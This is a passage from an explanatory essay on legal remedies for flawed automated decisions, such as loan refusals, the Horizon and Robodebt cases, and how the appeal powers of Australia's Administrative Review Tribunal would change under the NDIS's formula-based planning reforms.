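| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes, of the data | Yes, if an item is inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable | The agency and creditor at first, but usually the consumer in court |

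### An unsafe refusal is not an approval

In the earlier loan example, corrected data put an applicant's risk of default between 15% and 30%, so refusing her under a 20% cut-off was unsafe. Approving her would also be unsafe, since her risk may well be above the cut-off. The reviewer has found that the lender lacked good enough grounds for refusing her, but this finding does not establish what the lender should have decided.

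This matters less when the decision imposed a penalty. If a university annuls a finding of cheating, the student returns to where she was before the accusation. The university marks her essay like any other, and nobody has to declare that she wrote it. Annulling a conviction works the same way, except that the defendant may be retried.

Annulment restores much less when the decision refused something. A rejected loan applicant had no loan before the decision and has none after it is annulled. Annulling a disabled person's care budget could leave her worse off if no earlier budget comes back into force. In these cases somebody has to make a new decision, so the value of a right to have the old one set aside depends on the procedure for making the new one.

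| Remedy | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annul the decision | Penalties and accusations | Gives an applicant nothing |
| Send it back | The institution overlooked evidence or used an unfair procedure | The institution may repeat its answer |
| Substitute a new decision | The reviewer has the necessary powers and evidence | Costs more, and the reviewer may know less about the subject |
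| Suspend the decision during the review | Penalties and cuts to existing support | Harm continues if the decision was right |
| Delete data | A record is wrong, unlawful or unverifiable | Does not change decisions already made |
| Reverse a whole class | One fault affected many people | Includes people whose decisions were right |

People can sometimes have records about them deleted even when the records are accurate. In a separate judgment on the day of the *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA could not keep records of people's discharge from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. The records were true, but SCHUFA no longer had a lawful reason to hold them, so the people concerned could have them erased.

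Suspending a decision raises the question of who should bear the risk while nobody knows whether it was right. The earlier comparison of harms still applies, but only to harm done during the wait. Two months without a benefit can do more harm than two months of mistaken payments, so the case for suspending a benefit cut can be strong even if the challenger will probably lose. Suspension doesn't help someone who was refused a loan, because suspending the refusal doesn't approve the loan.

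Parliament's quashing of the Horizon convictions is the clearest example of reversing a whole class of decisions. A review of one case rarely reverses the rest of its class, as the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt showed. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that reviews should offer remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". The Platform Work Directive does something like this by requiring a platform to prevent similar decisions.

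### Sending a case back to the same system

If a tribunal sends a refusal back to a lender, and the lender runs the same model on the same file, the applicant will be refused again unless the model contains a random step. Even then, any change in the answer would be due to chance.

A second decision is worth having only if it is made differently from the first. When the university reconsidered the autistic student's case, for example, it could weigh evidence that the detector could not use. In the loan case, the reviewer could require the lender to correct the data, use another model, or give the case to a person who can depart from the model's answer. The reviewer could also reverse the burden of proof, so that the applicant succeeds unless the lender shows why she should not.

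A reviewer who only orders the institution to reconsider leaves all of this to the institution. Courts often have good reasons to do so, because the law may give the decision to an agency rather than a judge, and the agency may know the subject better. Those reasons are weaker when the agency's staff cannot change the program's answer.

### Australia's disability insurance scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 Australians. People who disagree with their plans can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can currently change a plan directly. In the year to June 2025 there were 7,132 new appeals, 76% more than the year before, and the decision changed in 73% of cases. This reversal rate shows how much the tribunal matters to the people who reach it, though it does not measure how many plans are wrong.

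*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) describes an internal briefing for staff at the agency that runs the NDIS. Under a new way of planning, an assessor interviews the participant and enters the answers into a tool called I-CAN, which generates a budget. Staff can currently amend the draft plans that software produces. Managers told them that they would not be able to alter the new budgets and could only accept the assessment or ask for another one.

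The agency's lawyers had advised that the same limit would apply on appeal. If a participant persuaded the tribunal that an assessment did not reflect her circumstances, the tribunal could order the agency to reassess her, but not an outside party. A day later, executives confirmed to a Senate committee that most participants would no longer be able to appeal their total funding externally, as Lyons (2025) reported in *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*. According to CathNews, a health official told senators that Parliament had passed the legislation allowing this the year before.

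The government's account is more reassuring. In January 2026, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing stated in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* that the tribunal's legal role would not change. The tribunal would still take the place of the original decision-maker, and could check whether the assessment had captured the person's needs and whether staff had applied the budget rules correctly. It could also arrange a full or partial replacement assessment.

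The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tribunal that takes the decision-maker's place has only the decision-maker's powers. If staff can no longer alter a budget, the tribunal could lose the ability to set a different figure even though its legal role is unchanged. It would then review whether the inputs were right, and the formula would determine the budget from them.

If an assessor forgot to record that a man needs help twice a night, a replacement assessment should correct his budget. But if the assessor recorded this accurately and the formula allows too little money for night care, a second assessment ordered by the tribunal will produce the same answers and the same budget. An appeal confined to the assessment and the correct use of the rules cannot deal with his complaint, which is about the formula. A new assessor might also score him differently for no good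 reason, and the department warns that a replacement assessment can lower the assessed needs as well as raise them.

The department justifies the change by saying that planning has no standard way of recording people's needs, and that this has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. That is a serious problem, and a common method would make it easier to see when two similar people receive different budgets. But a consistent method could still give everyone who needs night care too little. A tribunal that could depart from the formula in unusual cases would give up some consistency to catch such errors.

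None of this had taken effect by December 2026. Parliament passed a large package of NDIS changes on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The new planning starts on 1 April 2027 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026). How much power the tribunal keeps will depend partly on the detailed budget rules.

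The August legislation also lets the agency's chief executive use computer programs to make some decisions, with safeguards described in Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Before a program can make a decision that involves judgement, the chief executive must publish a set of objective circumstances and the outcome for each. A person decides any case that does not fit those circumstances. When a decision requires notice, the agency must tell people if a computer made it. The chief executive may replace a computer's decision if satisfied that it was "not correct or preferable", and may backdate the new decision to the day of the old one.

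"Correct or preferable" is the standard Australian tribunals use when they decide a case afresh, so a participant who challenges a decision does not need to prove that the program malfunctioned. Backdating means that the participant need not lose money because the correction took time. But the chief executive may replace the decision without having a duty to do so, and a participant who wants a replacement has to complain through the agency's ordinary channels. Existing rights to independent review continue, but the legislation does not create new ones.

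These safeguards would not automatically cover the new budgets. The legislation's list of decisions that a computer may make mainly covers the payment of claims and omits the sections on new budgets, though the minister can add more decisions later. The agency told Lyons that the new planning "is not an automated system", because trained assessors conduct the assessments. A formula could therefore determine a participant's budget, with staff unable to change it, and the right to notice and the power to replace the decision would not apply because a computer did not officially make it.

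The original decision stands during an internal review, according to NDIS's *Reviewing our decisions* (2026). A staff member who took no part in that decision reviews it on the evidence available at the time of the review. If the case goes to the tribunal, the decision usually stays in effect unless the participant asks the tribunal to suspend it, according to My Plan Manager's *Reviewing NDIS decisions*. A participant whose new plan cuts her support may therefore have to manage with less while she waits.

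A participant can also seek review when the agency makes no decision. If the agency does not respond within 90 days to a request to reassess a plan, the law treats the request as refused. Such a refusal contains no reasoning that the reviewer could find unsafe and no finding that the participant could prove wrong, so the reviewer has to decide the request afresh.

Parliament seems to have learned something from Robodebt about recovering debts. The agency must tell a participant that it believes she owes money and why, give her 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the debt. But participants must keep records for three years, and the agency warns that they may have to repay funding if they cannot show they used it correctly. This leaves much of the burden on them, although they know in advance what to keep and can offer other evidence if a record is missing.

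The legislation requires an independent review of its effects, including its effects on review and appeal rights. That review is due to begin in October 2027, six months after the new planning starts. Few disputes about the new budgets are likely to have reached the tribunal by then.
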